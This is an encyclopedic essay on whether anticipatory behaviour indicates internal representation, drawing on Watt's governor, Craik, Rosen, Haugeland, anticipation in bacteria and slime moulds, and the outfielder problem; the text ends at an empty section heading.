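# Anticipatory behaviour as a criterion for internal representation

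## The criterion and the ideas behind it

An internal representation is a state inside a system that stands for something else and guides the system's behaviour by doing so. Psychologists and neuroscientists often use such states to explain, for example, how a rat finds its way or how a person recognises a face, but they disagree about which organisms have them and how to tell. According to one common test, an organism has internal representations if it can act on information about things that are out of its view or still to come, and has none if it only reacts to present input.

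Suppose a mouse watches a cat walk behind a shed. No light, sound or smell from the cat now reaches the mouse, but the mouse stays in its hole, although it would have come out if the cat had left the yard. The yard looks the same in both cases, so the difference must be inside the mouse. Philosophers use four terms to describe the case. The *target* is what the representation is about, here the cat. The *vehicle* is the physical state that does the representing, presumably some pattern of activity in the mouse's brain. The *content* is what the vehicle conveys about the target, namely that the cat is behind the shed. The *consumer* is the part of the mouse that uses the vehicle, such as the circuits that settle whether the mouse leaves the hole. A representation is wrong when its content doesn't match the target, as when the cat has left through a hedge but the content is still that it is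 behind the shed.

The mouse uses its inner state *offline*, meaning that the state guides its behaviour without current input from its target, the cat. This is also called *decoupling*. A state that depends on current input from its target is used *online*. The criterion counts a target as absent whether it exists but is hidden, like the cat, or does not exist yet, like the winter for which a mouse stocks its hole in autumn. An organism might be able to act on one kind of absent target but not the other.

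### A device that only reacts

James Watt's centrifugal governor is the standard example of a system at the other extreme. It keeps a steam engine at a steady speed while the load changes, for instance as workers start and stop the sewing machines the engine drives. *Representing Time of Day* (Bechtel, 2011) describes the parts. The engine's flywheel turns a spindle, and two hinged arms with heavy balls at their ends hang from it. When the engine speeds up, the spindle turns faster and the balls swing outward, which widens the angle of the arms. A linkage joins the arms to the throttle valve and partly closes it as they rise, so less steam reaches the cylinder and the engine slows. If it slows too far, the balls drop, the valve opens and the engine speeds up again.

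Tim van Gelder, the philosopher who in 1995 proposed the governor as a better model of the mind than the digital computer, described the arms with this equation:

d²φ/dt² = (nω)² cos φ sin φ − (g/l) sin φ − r (dφ/dt)

Here φ is the angle of the arms, ω the speed of the engine, n the gearing, g gravity, l the length of the arms and r the friction at the hinges. The first term on the right is the outward swing from rotation, the second is the pull of gravity, and the third is the drag of the hinges. At a steady speed the arms hold still, so the terms for their motion are zero and the equation reduces to cos φ = g/(l n²ω²). Once the engine runs fast enough to lift the arms, each speed has its own angle, and the angle widens as the speed increases.

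The equation uses only current values. If a foreman is about to start ten more sewing machines, the governor does nothing until the engine begins to slow. This makes it a *reactive system*, one whose behaviour depends on its present input, or at most on a brief trace of recent input.

### Models that run ahead of events

The idea that a mind differs from such a device in having a model of the world is older than cognitive science. In *The Nature of Explanation*, the Cambridge psychologist Kenneth Craik (1943) began with an engineer who wants to know whether a bridge will bear a train. The engineer translates the bridge into words or numbers, reasons from these to further words or numbers, and translates the result back into a prediction about the bridge, all without sending a train across. Craik pointed out that machines could already do something similar. Kelvin's tide predictor uses pulleys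 and levers to combine oscillations of different frequencies so that their sum follows the rise and fall of the tide. Although it looks nothing like a tide, Craik counted it as a model because it "has a similar relation-structure to that of the process it imitates", meaning that it works in the same way in the respects that matter.

Craik hypothesised that nervous systems model the world. The sense organs translate events into neural patterns, the patterns interact, and the outcome excites the muscles. An organism with a "small-scale model" of the world and of its own possible actions could try out alternatives in its head and react to situations before they arose. Craik thought animals had a more restricted version of this ability. For example, an animal that represents danger before it comes can avoid it rather than learn from "repeated bitter experience".

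For Craik, a model is useful because it can predict, but similarity of structure is what makes it a model, and it may come before or after the thing it imitates. Such similarity is very common. An emptying pool parallels the discharge of a cat's electrified fur, but Craik did not conclude that either thinks about the other. Inorganic nature has these parallels but lacks the receptors and means of communication needed to use them. Both use and prediction have remained central in later theories. *The Mind as a Predictive Modelling Engine*, a thesis that builds a theory of mental representation out of Craik's work, takes prediction to be the core function of mental models.

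The theoretical biologist Robert Rosen turned the idea into a definition in 1985. An anticipatory system in Rosen's sense contains a predictive model of itself or its environment, and the model allows it to change state now "in accord with the model's predictions pertaining to a later instant". Chrisley, in *Some Foundational Issues Concerning Anticipatory Systems*, discusses a formal version, which amounts to this:

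x(t+1) = F(x(t), x*(t+1))

An anticipatory system's next state depends on its present state, x(t), and on x*(t+1), its prediction of that next state. The governor's equation has no term like x*. Chrisley adds that the prediction must be among the causes of what the system does, which the notation doesn't specify. A stone is therefore not an anticipatory system just because an observer finds it convenient to describe it in these terms.

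Rosen's definition is of little use as a test for animals. Every anticipatory system contains a model by definition, so a biologist who saw an animal prepare for winter would still have to find the model before calling the animal an anticipatory system. The test needs a more neutral starting point, so *anticipatory behaviour* here means behaviour suited to a state of affairs that has not yet occurred, whatever produces it.

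### Robots without models, and Haugeland's conditions

For a long time, few artificial intelligence researchers felt they needed a test for internal representation. They gave a robot an inner model of its surroundings, had it plan within the model, and then let it move. Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT, argued in 1991 that explicit models mostly got in the way, and that a robot does better to use the world as its own model. Such a robot senses a chair again whenever the chair matters, instead of storing its position and keeping the record up to date. Brooks built robots out of layers of simple control that ran side by side. One layer steered away from obstacles, another made the robot wander, and a third drew it towards distant places. None of them consulted a central map. Brooks may not have meant to reject representation entirely. In a later passage, quoted in the retrospective *Intelligence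 without Representation*, Brooks remarked that critics often took the 1991 paper to advocate no representation at all.

Brooks's robots and van Gelder's governor belonged to a wider movement. Facchin, in *Defusing the representation-hungry challenge*, describes a marked rise of anti-representationalism in the early 1990s, which rested partly on working machines and not only on philosophical argument. After that, nobody could safely infer an inner model from the mere fact that a system coped with its surroundings. Representationalists had to say what a model does that a sensor cannot. Andy Clark and Josefa Toribio, who in 1994 objected that the new machines had only faced problems where the surroundings supplied the needed information, took their account of representation from the philosopher John Haugeland. Haugeland had set three conditions in 1991. A system is representational if:

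1. it coordinates its behaviour with something that is not reliably present;
2. it does so by having something stand in for that thing;
3. the stand-in belongs to a general representational scheme.

The mouse meets the condition about absence, but the governor fails it because the engine's speed acts on the arms for as long as the engine runs. "Not reliably present" is weaker than "absent", so the cat may be in full view while the mouse uses its stand-in, provided that the mouse could not count on seeing the cat. The requirement of a stand-in concerns the inside of the system, and watching the mouse does not establish that it is met. The requirement of a scheme rules out isolated stand-ins. A stand-in for a cat behind the shed should belong to a system that also includes stand-ins for a cat under the porch and a dog behind the shed.

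Facchin objects that the scheme condition is circular, because it explains what a representational system is by way of a representational scheme. The objection is fair if one wants a definition. Haugeland's main business was elsewhere, as Roth, in *Haugeland on Representational Genera*, makes clear: the essay asks how picture-like schemes differ from language-like ones, and for that purpose Haugeland could take it for granted that both represent. Anyone who wants to use the conditions as a test needs a replacement, and one is available. Bechtel quotes a definition by the philosopher Anthony Chemero on which changes in the vehicle must have the function of adapting the consumer to corresponding changes in the environment. Put a dog where the cat was, and a matching change in the vehicle should fit the mouse's behaviour to dogs. An experimenter could look for that pattern without having decided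 beforehand what is representational. (Chemero does speak of a representation "producer" and "consumer", but these can be picked out by what they do.)

### Whether the governor represents

Van Gelder, too, defined a representation as something that stands in for a further state of affairs under a general scheme and so lets the system behave appropriately towards it. His definition omits Haugeland's requirement that the thing represented not be reliably present. He still thought that the governor had no representations, because he held that the equations explain everything it does. Bechtel accepts the equations but concludes that the governor does have representations. On his account, the angle of the arms is the vehicle, the engine's speed is the content (Bechtel uses "content" for what a representation refers to), and the throttle valve is the consumer. Watt put the arms there because the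 valve needed information about speed in a form that a linkage could use.

To show that the equations themselves support this, Bechtel borrows a step from a philosopher named Nielsen, who solves van Gelder's equation for the engine's speed:

ω = (1/n) √[(d²φ/dt² + (g/l) sin φ + r dφ/dt) / (cos φ sin φ)]

The engine's speed at any instant follows from the angle of the arms, the rate at which the angle changes, and its acceleration. This answers another of van Gelder's objections, that the arms always lag slightly behind the engine and so at best misrepresent its speed. Only the angle lags, and the full motion of the arms still gives the current speed. It is less clear that the valve can use this information, because the linkage passes on the position of the arms. The arms may therefore carry information about speed that does not all reach the valve, its consumer.

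Miłkowski (2015), in *Satisfaction conditions in anticipatory mechanisms*, rejects Bechtel's reading because nothing in the governor registers a mistake. An onlooker can call it an error when the arms are at the wrong angle for the speed, but the governor just moves in response to new input and never compares its earlier output with the result. For Miłkowski, a representation needs *system-detectable error*, a mistake the system itself can detect, for example by checking a prediction against its outcome. *Predictions in the eye of the beholder* (2020) redescribes the governor in terms of active inference, a theory that treats perception and action as ways of keeping prediction and sensation in line. But being describable in this way does not make a prediction one of the causes at work in the governor, which is what Chrisley's standard requires.

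These writers agree about how the governor works but disagree about what counts as a representation. In the mouse's case, most would agree that a stored, correctable record of the cat's position counts as one, but whether the mouse has such a record is an open question.

### Four claims in one criterion

The criterion can be read in two ways. On the *evidential* reading, anticipation is a sign of representation, as a fever is a sign of infection. On the *constitutive* reading, offline use is part of what a representation is. Facchin draws a similar distinction when interpreting Clark and Toribio, who in Facchin's view issued an empirical challenge and did not claim that absent targets logically require representations. Pezzulo (2008), in *Coordinating with the Future*, is closer to the constitutive reading, and defines a true cognitive mind, "as opposed to a merely adaptive system", by its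 building of representations of what is not yet true or perceivable. Strictly, this is a claim about minds, though Pezzulo also grounds representation itself in the ability to predict. Liu (2012), in *Intentionality of Strong Anticipation in Motor Behaviors*, agrees that the governor is merely adaptive but argues that anticipation without models comes first, and that internal models make it more efficient and flexible.

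Each reading contains a claim of sufficiency and a claim of necessity, and different findings bear on each.

| Claim | What it asserts | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Evidential sufficiency | Anticipatory behaviour is good evidence that an organism has representations | Anticipatory behaviour in systems that have none |
| Evidential necessity | A lack of anticipatory behaviour is good evidence that an organism has no representations | Organisms that only react, but have representations on other evidence |
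| Constitutive sufficiency | An inner state that guides behaviour offline is thereby a representation | A state in offline use that lacks something else a representation needs, perhaps detectable error |
| Constitutive necessity | Nothing is a representation unless the system can use it offline | A state tied to present input that does everything else a representation does |

If Bechtel is right about the governor, constitutive necessity is false. He even requires that a controller has at some time been coupled to the thing it represents. It may still run detached for a while, as engineers' emulators do when they stand in for a machine whose signals are unavailable.

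A single clear counterexample refutes a constitutive claim, but evidential claims are matters of degree. Anticipation could be strong evidence for representations even if its absence is only weak evidence against them. Suppose that three in ten species with representations pass some test of anticipation, compared with one in a hundred species without them. Passing then multiplies the odds that a species has representations by thirty, while failing multiplies them by about 0.7.

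How good the evidence is depends on how easily anticipation arises without a model, and physics supplies at least one case. Stepp and Turvey (2009), in *On strong anticipation*, describe two lasers, a transmitter and a receiver. The transmitter's own output returns to it after a delay τ, while the receiver gets the transmitter's beam at once. With x for the state of the transmitter and y for that of the receiver:

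dx/dt = −a x(t) − b sin x(t − τ)

dy/dt = −a y(t) − b sin x(t)

The transmitter's equation, written for time t + τ, has the same form as the receiver's, so y(t) = x(t + τ) is a solution. Any gap between y(t) and x(t + τ) shrinks exponentially at the rate a. The receiver therefore settles into the state that the transmitter will reach τ later, even when the transmitter's behaviour is chaotic. It contains no model of the transmitter, but it receives the transmitter's signal before the transmitter feeds that signal back to itself. Stepp and Turvey follow the systems theorist Daniel Dubois in calling this *strong anticipation*, which arises from lawful coupling, in contrast to *weak anticipation*, which relies on a model. Miłkowski, who defends representations, concedes that anticipation of the laser kind need not involve any. The lasers do not refute evidential sufficiency, because two lasers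 on a bench are little evidence of how often animals anticipate events in this way, but they do mean that its defenders have to examine the mechanism behind the anticipation.

Even when an organism has an internal process that runs without its target present, its behaviour may not reveal what that process stands for. Chipmunks forage at the hours best suited to avoiding predators, and Bechtel lists this among the activities that stay keyed to the time of day when all outside cues, such as daylight and changes in temperature, are missing. An internal clock keeps them on schedule. The clock tracks the time of day, and natural selection could have matched the chipmunks' foraging hours to the habits of predators over many generations. Their timing could therefore fit a danger that is absent, and so appear to meet the criterion easily, without any chipmunk having a state that stands for a predator.

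## Bacteria and slime moulds that prepare for what comes next

Some single cells also have clocks like the chipmunk's, and biologists can often trace their behaviour to particular genes and proteins. This makes microbes a good test of evidential sufficiency, the claim that anticipatory behaviour is good evidence of representations. Few people would say a bacterium has a model of the world. If bacteria still anticipate events, either anticipation is weaker evidence than it seemed, or some representations are much simpler than a mouse's record of a cat.

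### How E. coli climbs a gradient

The gut bacterium *Escherichia coli* is the usual example of an organism that only reacts. It swims towards food such as the amino acid aspartate, although it cannot steer and is too short to compare the concentrations at its two ends reliably. When its flagella, the filaments that drive it, turn anticlockwise, they form a bundle and push the cell forward in a *run* of about a second. When some of them turn clockwise, the bundle comes apart and the cell *tumbles* for about a tenth of a second, then sets off in a new and largely random direction. It climbs a gradient by tumbling less often while the concentration is rising, which makes runs in a good direction last longer. The mechanism works like this:

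1. Receptors on the cell's surface control an enzyme called CheA. Active CheA attaches phosphate to a small protein, CheY, which then diffuses to the flagellar motors and makes them turn clockwise. More CheA activity therefore means more tumbling.
2. Aspartate that binds to the receptors makes CheA less active, so the cell keeps running.
3. Other enzymes add methyl groups to the receptors or remove them. Methyl groups raise CheA's activity again, and over some seconds their number settles at the level that restores the normal rate of tumbling.

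A simple model captures the third step. Let c be the concentration of aspartate, m the level of methylation in suitable units, and a the activity of CheA:

a = G(m − ln c)

dm/dt = k(a₀ − a)

G is an increasing function, a₀ is the resting activity and k sets the speed of adjustment. At any steady concentration, a returns to a₀ and m settles at ln c plus a constant. When c changes, m follows a few seconds late, so the rate of tumbling depends on the difference between the current concentration and that of a moment ago. Researchers who tethered cells to glass in the 1980s found that the cells compare the concentration over roughly the last second with that over about the three seconds before it.

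*E. coli* still counts as reactive despite this memory, because the definition used here allows for a brief trace of recent input. But the memory is awkward for the criterion. The methyl groups guide the cell by the concentration of three seconds ago, which no longer exists. Read literally, the criterion would count that as decoupling. The best reply is that the methyl groups guide the cell only in combination with current input, and that in an even solution new input overwrites them within seconds.

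Even the swimming involves a weak form of prediction, since a longer run helps only if the concentration keeps rising. The soil bacterium *Myxococcus xanthus* is a similar case. *The cognitive cell*, a review of bacterial behaviour, reports that a drop in nutrients is enough to make its cells gather into spore-bearing mounds, and that the process stops if nutrients increase again. Biologists had long assumed that starvation was the trigger. The behaviour could be described as a reaction to the present decline or as preparation for starvation. To distinguish the two, an experimenter needs a cue that differs in kind from the event it precedes.

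### Links that natural selection has fixed

Warmth and lack of oxygen are such a pair. When *E. coli* enters a mammal's mouth, it warms to 37°C at once, but it runs out of oxygen only later, as it moves into the gut. Tagkopoulos, Liu and Tavazoie (2008), in *Predictive Behavior Within Microbial Genetic Networks*, reasoned that a cell would benefit if warming alone made it start switching to life without oxygen before the oxygen ran out. They grew the bacteria in vessels that let them change temperature and oxygen separately, and measured gene activity across the whole genome. Warming from 25°C to 37°C turned down the genes for oxygen-based respiration although the vessel still held plenty of oxygen. Over all genes, the response to warming correlated with the response to oxygen loss at r = 0.39. The corresponding figures were −0.06 for ultraviolet light and 0.11 for osmotic stress, so a general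 stress response is an unlikely explanation.

The two sets of genes might still be linked for a chemical reason unrelated to the gut. To check, the team let the bacteria evolve in an environment that reversed the natural order: oxygen rose about 40 minutes after each warming and fell about 40 minutes after each cooling. In fewer than a hundred generations, growth in the warm, oxygen-rich phase rose by more than half. Sixteen minutes after warming, the correlation was 0.53 in the parent strain and 0.19 in the evolved one. The cell's chemistry therefore does not fix the link in place. Its origin is less certain, and Tagkopoulos and colleagues acknowledge that an unknown feature of the wild habitat may have produced it.

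Loss of oxygen also turned on the genes that protect against heat, though in nature the heat comes first. A cell that used warmth to predict low oxygen would need the link in only one direction. A two-way link makes more sense if both cues are signs that the cell is now inside an animal. Tagkopoulos and colleagues themselves suggest that the bacterium may use cues that occur together to reinforce its "perception of its immediate environment".

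Bacteria that travel down the gut meet the sugar lactose some hours before the sugar maltose. In *Adaptive prediction of environmental changes by microorganisms*, Mitchell, Romano and colleagues (2009) found that lactose switches on the bacteria's maltose genes, but maltose has no effect on their lactose genes. *Adaptive Environmental Conditioning* (Mitchell, 2009), the doctoral thesis behind the paper, reports that lactose switched on the maltose genes to a little over a third of the level that maltose itself produced. Cells that spent three hours with lactose before moving to maltose grew slightly better than cells without that exposure. Reversing the order brought no benefit, and neither did replacing lactose with galactose or sucrose. Three lineages that had lived for 500 generations with lactose but no maltose had lost much of the response, though they could still use maltose.

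The thesis also reports on wine yeast, which encounters heat during fermentation and later oxidative stress, the damage that reactive oxygen does to cells. Mitchell tested 29 mutant strains, each with a defect in one gene from a group that heat switches on. Of these strains, 65% were more sensitive to oxidative stress than normal yeast, but none was more sensitive to heat. So heat switches on genes that the yeast doesn't need against heat but does need later. This is better evidence of preparation than the correlations in *E. coli*, because it rules out that the genes are just useful in both conditions.

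Such links may be uncommon. *Indirect and suboptimal control of gene expression is widespread in bacteria* reports a search through 203 pairs of growth conditions in another species, *Shewanella oneidensis*, in which only two pairs looked like anticipation. In the stronger case, amino acids turned on genes for feeding on gelatin, probably because the bacterium cannot distinguish amino acids from the protein fragments in gelatin.

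Rai, Kim and Tagkopoulos (2022), in *Understanding the Formation and Mechanism of Anticipatory Responses in Escherichia coli*, compared seven carbon sources and found 67% of the anticipatory responses they expected from the layout of the gut. Galactose was an exception. It is most abundant near the front of the intestine and maltose near the end, so galactose should turn the maltose genes on, but it turns them off. Galactose's position also weakens one of Mitchell's controls, which used it as a sugar that should not help cells prepare for maltose. On Rai and colleagues' map, it should help about as much as lactose.

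Rai and colleagues attribute the exception to the loss of fitness that the link would cause. Their mutants, in which galactose does turn on the maltose genes, were 12% to 20% less fit than the original strain. This explanation may be right, but it is too easy to explain the presence or absence of any link by its benefits and burdens unless these are measured in advance. Mitchell tested an explanation of this kind for the lactose genes by switching them on artificially up to half an hour before lactose arrived. A model based on earlier measurements of burden and benefit predicted the effect on growth well, with no adjustable parameters.

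In all these cases the predictive information lies in the genes. A cell prepares for maltose the first time it is exposed to lactose, and no cell learns the sequence from experience. As Yitzhak Pilpel, Mitchell's supervisor, put it in the Weizmann Institute's *It Pays to Plan Ahead* (2009), "evolution over many generations replaces conditioned learning". Evolution doesn't always do this quickly. Mitchell exposed bacteria to maltose followed by heat shock, or by lactose, in 113 cycles over nearly four months, and detected no new link.

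### Clocks in cyanobacteria

Cyanobacteria, which live by photosynthesis, have another source of predictive information, a daily clock made of three proteins called KaiA, KaiB and KaiC. KaiC gains and loses phosphate groups in a fixed order, and *A model of the circadian clock in the cyanobacterium Cyanothece* notes that the three purified proteins sustain a cycle of roughly 24 hours in a test tube if supplied with chemical energy. In the living cell, a protein called RpaA relays timing signals from KaiC to the genes. More than 60% of the protein-coding genes in one species follow the daily rhythm even in constant light, according to *Switching of metabolic programs in response to light availability*, while cells without RpaA get stuck in a dawn-like state.

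The clock lets cells act before the light changes. Some species fix nitrogen with an enzyme that oxygen from photosynthesis would disable, and they make more of it just before dark (*Environmental fluctuations and their effects on microbial communities, populations and individuals*). This works only if the clock's period fits the length of the day. *Reconstruction of the ancient cyanobacterial proto-circadian clock system KaiABC* (2025) compared bacteria carrying reconstructed ancient clock genes with bacteria carrying the modern ones. On an 18-hour day, like that of about 950 million years ago, the bacteria with the ancient genes eventually grew slightly better. On a 24-hour day, those with the modern genes did far better after the first four days.

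The same proteins help cyanobacteria prepare for winter. Quanta Magazine's *Even a Single Bacterial Cell Can Sense the Seasons Changing* (2024) describes experiments by Luísa Jabbur, Carl Johnson and colleagues. They kept three groups of cells warm for eight days, one with 8 hours of light a day, one with 12 and one with 16, and then put all three in ice water. The short-day cells survived at up to three times the rate of the others. They had changed the fats in their membranes to keep them fluid in the cold. Since all the groups had been equally warm, day length must have been the cue. When the team deleted the genes for the three clock proteins, the short-day cells lost their advantage.

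*Bacteria can anticipate the seasons* reports that these cells can divide every five or six hours, and the American Society for Microbiology's *Bacteria Detect Changes in Seasons* states that they need at least four cycles of light and dark before they respond. The run of short days therefore lasts longer than any one generation. Each cell presumably passes some record of recent day lengths to its daughters, but nobody yet knows what that record is. The other part of the predictive information, the connection between short days and cold, must lie in the genes, because the cells could not have learned it in eight warm days.

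### A slime mould that slows down on time

The slime mould *Physarum polycephalum* comes closest to learning, as an individual, when to expect something. In its feeding stage it is a single giant cell, or plasmodium, that crawls at about a centimetre an hour. In *Amoebae Anticipate Periodic Events* (2008), Saigusa, Tero and colleagues let plasmodia crawl along narrow lanes in warm, humid air and recorded their positions every ten minutes. Three times, at equal intervals, they made the air cooler and drier for ten minutes, and the plasmodia slowed down. The air then stayed humid, but many plasmodia still slowed down when a fourth dry pulse would have been due.

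The average speed of 43 trained plasmodia fell significantly when the next pulse was due. The team compared them with 39 controls that had received no regular pulses. In a larger set of 121 trials with pulses an hour apart, 30% of the plasmodia slowed at one due time, 20% at two and 10% at three, while 40% did not slow on schedule. The effect appeared at every interval tested, from 30 to 90 minutes. Natural changes with such periods are rare, so a separate response to each one probably did not evolve. Saigusa and colleagues infer a general capacity to learn periods, though the effect might also be a by-product of rhythms that the cell has for other reasons.

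Their model needs only those rhythms. It treats the plasmodium as a large collection of chemical oscillators with many different periods. Each has a phase φ that runs from 0 to 1, and the phase changes like this:

dφ/dt = ω + ε H(t) sin(2πφ) + ξ

Here ω is the oscillator's natural frequency, ε the strength of dry air's effect, and ξ a small noise term. H(t) is 1 during a dry pulse and 0 otherwise. An oscillator promotes movement most at phase 0 and least at phase ½, and a dry pulse pushes every oscillator towards ½. At first the phases are scattered, so the oscillators' effects cancel out. An oscillator whose period is close to the interval between pulses is at about the same phase each time a pulse arrives, so the pushes add up, and all such oscillators fall into step. After the last pulse they stay in step for a while and slow the plasmodium when the next pulse would have come. Because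 their periods differ slightly, they eventually drift out of step.

The model also reproduces a stranger result. Hours after the slowing had faded, a single dry pulse made the slime mould slow down again an hour later. In the model, oscillators with exactly the same frequency are still in step with one another after the slowing fades, and the new pulse realigns the different groups. Saigusa and colleagues hesitate to call this recall because it happened only with the 60-minute interval, not with 40 or 80 minutes.

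Whether the plasmodium learns depends on the definition. *Relation between learning process and morphology of transport tube network* defines learning as any change of internal state after a stimulus that leads to an appropriate change in the response to that stimulus. By that standard, changes in *E. coli*'s methyl groups arguably qualify too. A more useful difference is that the methyl groups only modify the response to current input, whereas the plasmodium's oscillators produce a slowdown when nothing in the surroundings prompts it. Slime moulds also keep records that involve no prediction. The plasmodium's internal tubes widen where a lot of fluid flows and shrink where little does, so their widths record past flow. *A minimal model of cognition based on oscillatory and current-based reinforcement processes* (2025) builds on this process, which helps the plasmodium find short paths to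 food.

### Whether microbes represent what is coming

One response to these cases is that anticipation cannot suffice for representation, since bacteria anticipate and have no representations. Riegler (2001), in *The Role of Anticipation in Cognition*, offers the fullest reasons for it. Riegler rejects Rosen's model-based definition and traces anticipation to *canalization*. The term comes from the biologist Conrad Waddington, who pictured a developing embryo as a ball rolling down through branching valleys. A ball in a valley ends up where the valley ends, and it needs no map to get there. Riegler likens this to a water chute, whose bends carry every rider to the pool. A greylag goose that is rolling a stray egg back to its nest completes the movement even if someone takes the egg away halfway, and hibernating animals prepare for their first winter without ever having seen one. In each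 case the way the animal is built leads it to a useful result. (Riegler calls this strong anticipation, although a hibernating animal is not coupled to the coming winter as one laser is to another.)

The lactose and maltose case fits this account very well, because lactose starts a process in the bacterium that natural selection has matched to what usually follows. Riegler, however, extends the account to dogs and people. Part of his argument rests on the frame problem, the difficulty of working out which of an action's countless consequences matter. This problem counts against a model made of explicit statements from which the animal must deduce everything, but hardly against one like Kelvin's tide predictor, which works without deduction. Riegler gives good reasons to think that anticipation can arise without a model, but much weaker reasons to think that it always does.

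The weaker conclusion still counts against evidential sufficiency. Suppose again that three in ten species with representations pass a test of anticipation. If one in five species without representations also passes, rather than one in a hundred, passing multiplies the odds that a species has representations by 1.5 rather than 30. This calculation assumes that the microbes that pass have no representations, which defenders of the other response deny.

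Tagkopoulos and colleagues use the term "internal representations" for microbes and suggest that a bacterium's regulatory network may be a probabilistic model of its environment in physical form. They support this partly with a simulation in which artificial cells evolved in worlds where signals preceded food. In the hardest world, food came shortly after either of two signals alone, but not after both together. The fittest cell had 31 regulatory links, 11 of them essential. In that cell, the first signal led to the production of a protein, P2, which started production of the raw material for a food-harvesting protein but blocked the final step. When the signal stopped, P2 quickly broke down, the block lifted, and the harvesting protein appeared just as the food did.

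For a short time after the signal ended and before the food arrived, the stock of raw material determined what the cell would do next. If offline use is sufficient for representation, that stock represented food. But a timer set for a cake also does something useful after a delay, and few people would say that it represents the cake. It is also unclear what the state inside a warmed *E. coli* would represent. One candidate is low oxygen, which sends the cell no signal while it is still minutes away and so counts as absent in the sense Facchin takes from Clark and Toribio. But the state might just as well represent a present condition, such as being warm or being in a gut.

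The cyanobacterial clock is a better candidate for representation. KaiC's phosphate groups are the vehicle, the time of day is the target, and RpaA and the genes it controls are the consumer. The clock keeps running without daylight, and it can be wrong, for example when an experimenter shifts the hours of light. By the standard Bechtel applies to the governor, this is easily enough for representation. But the clock represents the current time. The cell acts in advance because selection has set certain genes to switch on before dusk, so one can accept that the clock represents the time without appealing to anticipation.

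Miłkowski's demand for system-detectable error is harder to meet. A bacterium that turns on its maltose genes and never meets maltose does not register the mistake. Mitchell's strains lost the useless response only over hundreds of generations, presumably because cells without it left more descendants. In the slime mould model, the sine term provides a kind of correction when a pulse arrives. It is zero for an oscillator already at phase ½ and shifts one that is a little early or late. But when an expected pulse does not arrive, H stays at zero and the oscillators carry on as before. The plasmodium has slowed down for nothing, yet its oscillators are in the same state as if a pulse had arrived but been too weak to affect them.

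## Fielders and dragonflies intercepting a moving target

A bacterium can prepare for maltose because lactose has preceded it countless times, and natural selection has had time to link the two. A baseball outfielder running to catch a high ball has no such history, since no earlier ball landed in quite the same place. The *outfielder problem* is the question of how fielders still reach the ball in time. It is one of the favourite examples of opponents of internal models, even though it looks like a task that only such a model could solve.

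### Two ways to reach a fly ball

One way to intercept a ball is to predict where it will land. If a ball leaves the bat at eye height with a horizontal speed v of 15 m/s and a vertical speed u of 20 m/s, and air resistance is ignored, it returns to eye height after T = 2u/g, or about 4.1 seconds with g at 9.81 m/s², at a distance of vT, about 61 metres. Stepp and Turvey use this method to illustrate Rosen's idea of a model. The fielder translates the sight of the ball into something like speeds, applies something like mechanics, and translates the answer back into a place and a time. A fielder who did this well could stop watching the ball. Three authors writing in *Science* in 1995 thought that great outfielders do that. *Keeping Your Eyes Continuously on the Ball While Running* recounts their example, Willie Mays's catch in the 1954 World Series, about 145 metres from home plate.

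The other way goes back to a 1968 paper by Chapman and needs no estimate of the landing point. Consider what someone standing at the landing point sees. At time t the ball's height above eye level is

y = ut − gt²/2 = (g/2) t (T − t)

and its horizontal distance from the observer is v(T − t). Dividing the height by the distance gives the tangent of the elevation angle α, the angle between the horizontal and the line of sight to the ball:

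tan α = gt / (2v)

The factor T − t cancels, so the tangent grows at a steady rate, here 0.327 per second. From other places on the ball's path it doesn't:

| Where the observer stands | tan α after 1 s | after 2 s | after 3 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the landing point | 0.33 | 0.65 | 0.98 |
| 10 m too far back | 0.27 | 0.50 | 0.61 |
| 10 m too far forward | 0.42 | 0.96 | 2.57 |

The tangent gives the height of the ball's image on an imaginary upright screen, so researchers call any change in the tangent's rate of growth *optical acceleration*. *Plant Bioinspired Ecological Robotics* gives the resulting rule. If the image slows down, the ball will land in front of the observer. If it speeds up, the ball will fly overhead, and if its speed stays constant, the ball will arrive at the observer's eye.

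A fielder can apply the rule while running. Suppose the fielder adjusts their speed so that the tangent keeps growing at some steady rate c, which means that tan α = ct. The horizontal distance between fielder and ball is then

d = y / tan α = g(T − t) / (2c)

This distance shrinks steadily and reaches zero at time T, just as the ball comes down. The fielder doesn't need to know g, v or T. A fielder who starts 10 metres too far back, for example, can keep the tangent growing at 0.281 per second by running forward at a steady 2.5 m/s, and covers the 10 metres in the 4.1 seconds available.

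People do seem to run like this. *Base on balls for the Chapman strategy* lists several studies in which catchers adjusted their speed to keep optical acceleration close to zero. For balls hit to one side, a similar strategy is to run so that the ball appears to move in a straight line. *Embodied Cognition is Not What you Think it is* points out that neither strategy requires any prediction of where the ball will be. The running is still anticipatory behaviour in the sense used here, because it suits a landing that has not yet happened, but the fielder does it online, with the ball in view. However, fielders can also tell whether a ball is out of reach, and Postma, Smith and colleagues (2017), in *When a Fly Ball Is Out of Reach*, concluded that fielders do not base this judgement on optical acceleration.

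### A test with altered gravity

The two methods usually bring a fielder to the same place by similar paths, so it takes unusual conditions to separate them. Aguado and López-Moliner (2025), in *The predictive outfielder*, created such conditions in virtual reality. Eleven people ran to meet simulated soccer balls that came from 40 metres away and landed 3 metres from where the runner had started. Gravity was normal, 10% weaker or 10% stronger. A fielder who simply cancels optical acceleration makes no use of a value for gravity. Aguado and López-Moliner proposed that fielders do use one, and that they estimate the time left before the ball lands like this:

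time left = 2s (dα/dt) / (gθ cos α)

Here s is the ball's real diameter and θ is the angle it takes up in the fielder's view. The time left and the ball's apparent motion together give the landing point. A fielder who assumes normal gravity when it is stronger will overestimate the time left and misjudge where the ball will land.

Changes in gravity altered the runners' paths as this model predicts. In stronger gravity, for instance, their paths curved more when they ran forward and less when they ran backward. A simulated runner that cancelled optical acceleration did not reproduce the pattern, even when Aguado and López-Moliner gave it extra adjustable parameters. In the best-fitting version of their own model, runners gave normal gravity a weight of 19% and the simulated gravity 81%.

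This is good evidence that people don't rely on optical acceleration alone, at least over short runs in a headset. It is weaker evidence for an internal model, because the formula continually updates its estimate from current visual input and so needs the ball in view. Even the value for gravity might not be stored, since Aguado and López-Moliner allow that runners could get it from a combination of visual cues. On their account, fielders do predict the landing point, but they could do so by combining what they see in a fixed way, without internally simulating the ball's flight.

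People may also switch between methods. *Computational elements of natural vision* describes an attempt by Belousov and colleagues to explain the various catching strategies as solutions to one problem, controlling movement under uncertainty. In their model, as Aguado and López-Moliner summarise it, the catcher relies on prediction when there is little time to observe the ball.

### Anticipation by coupling

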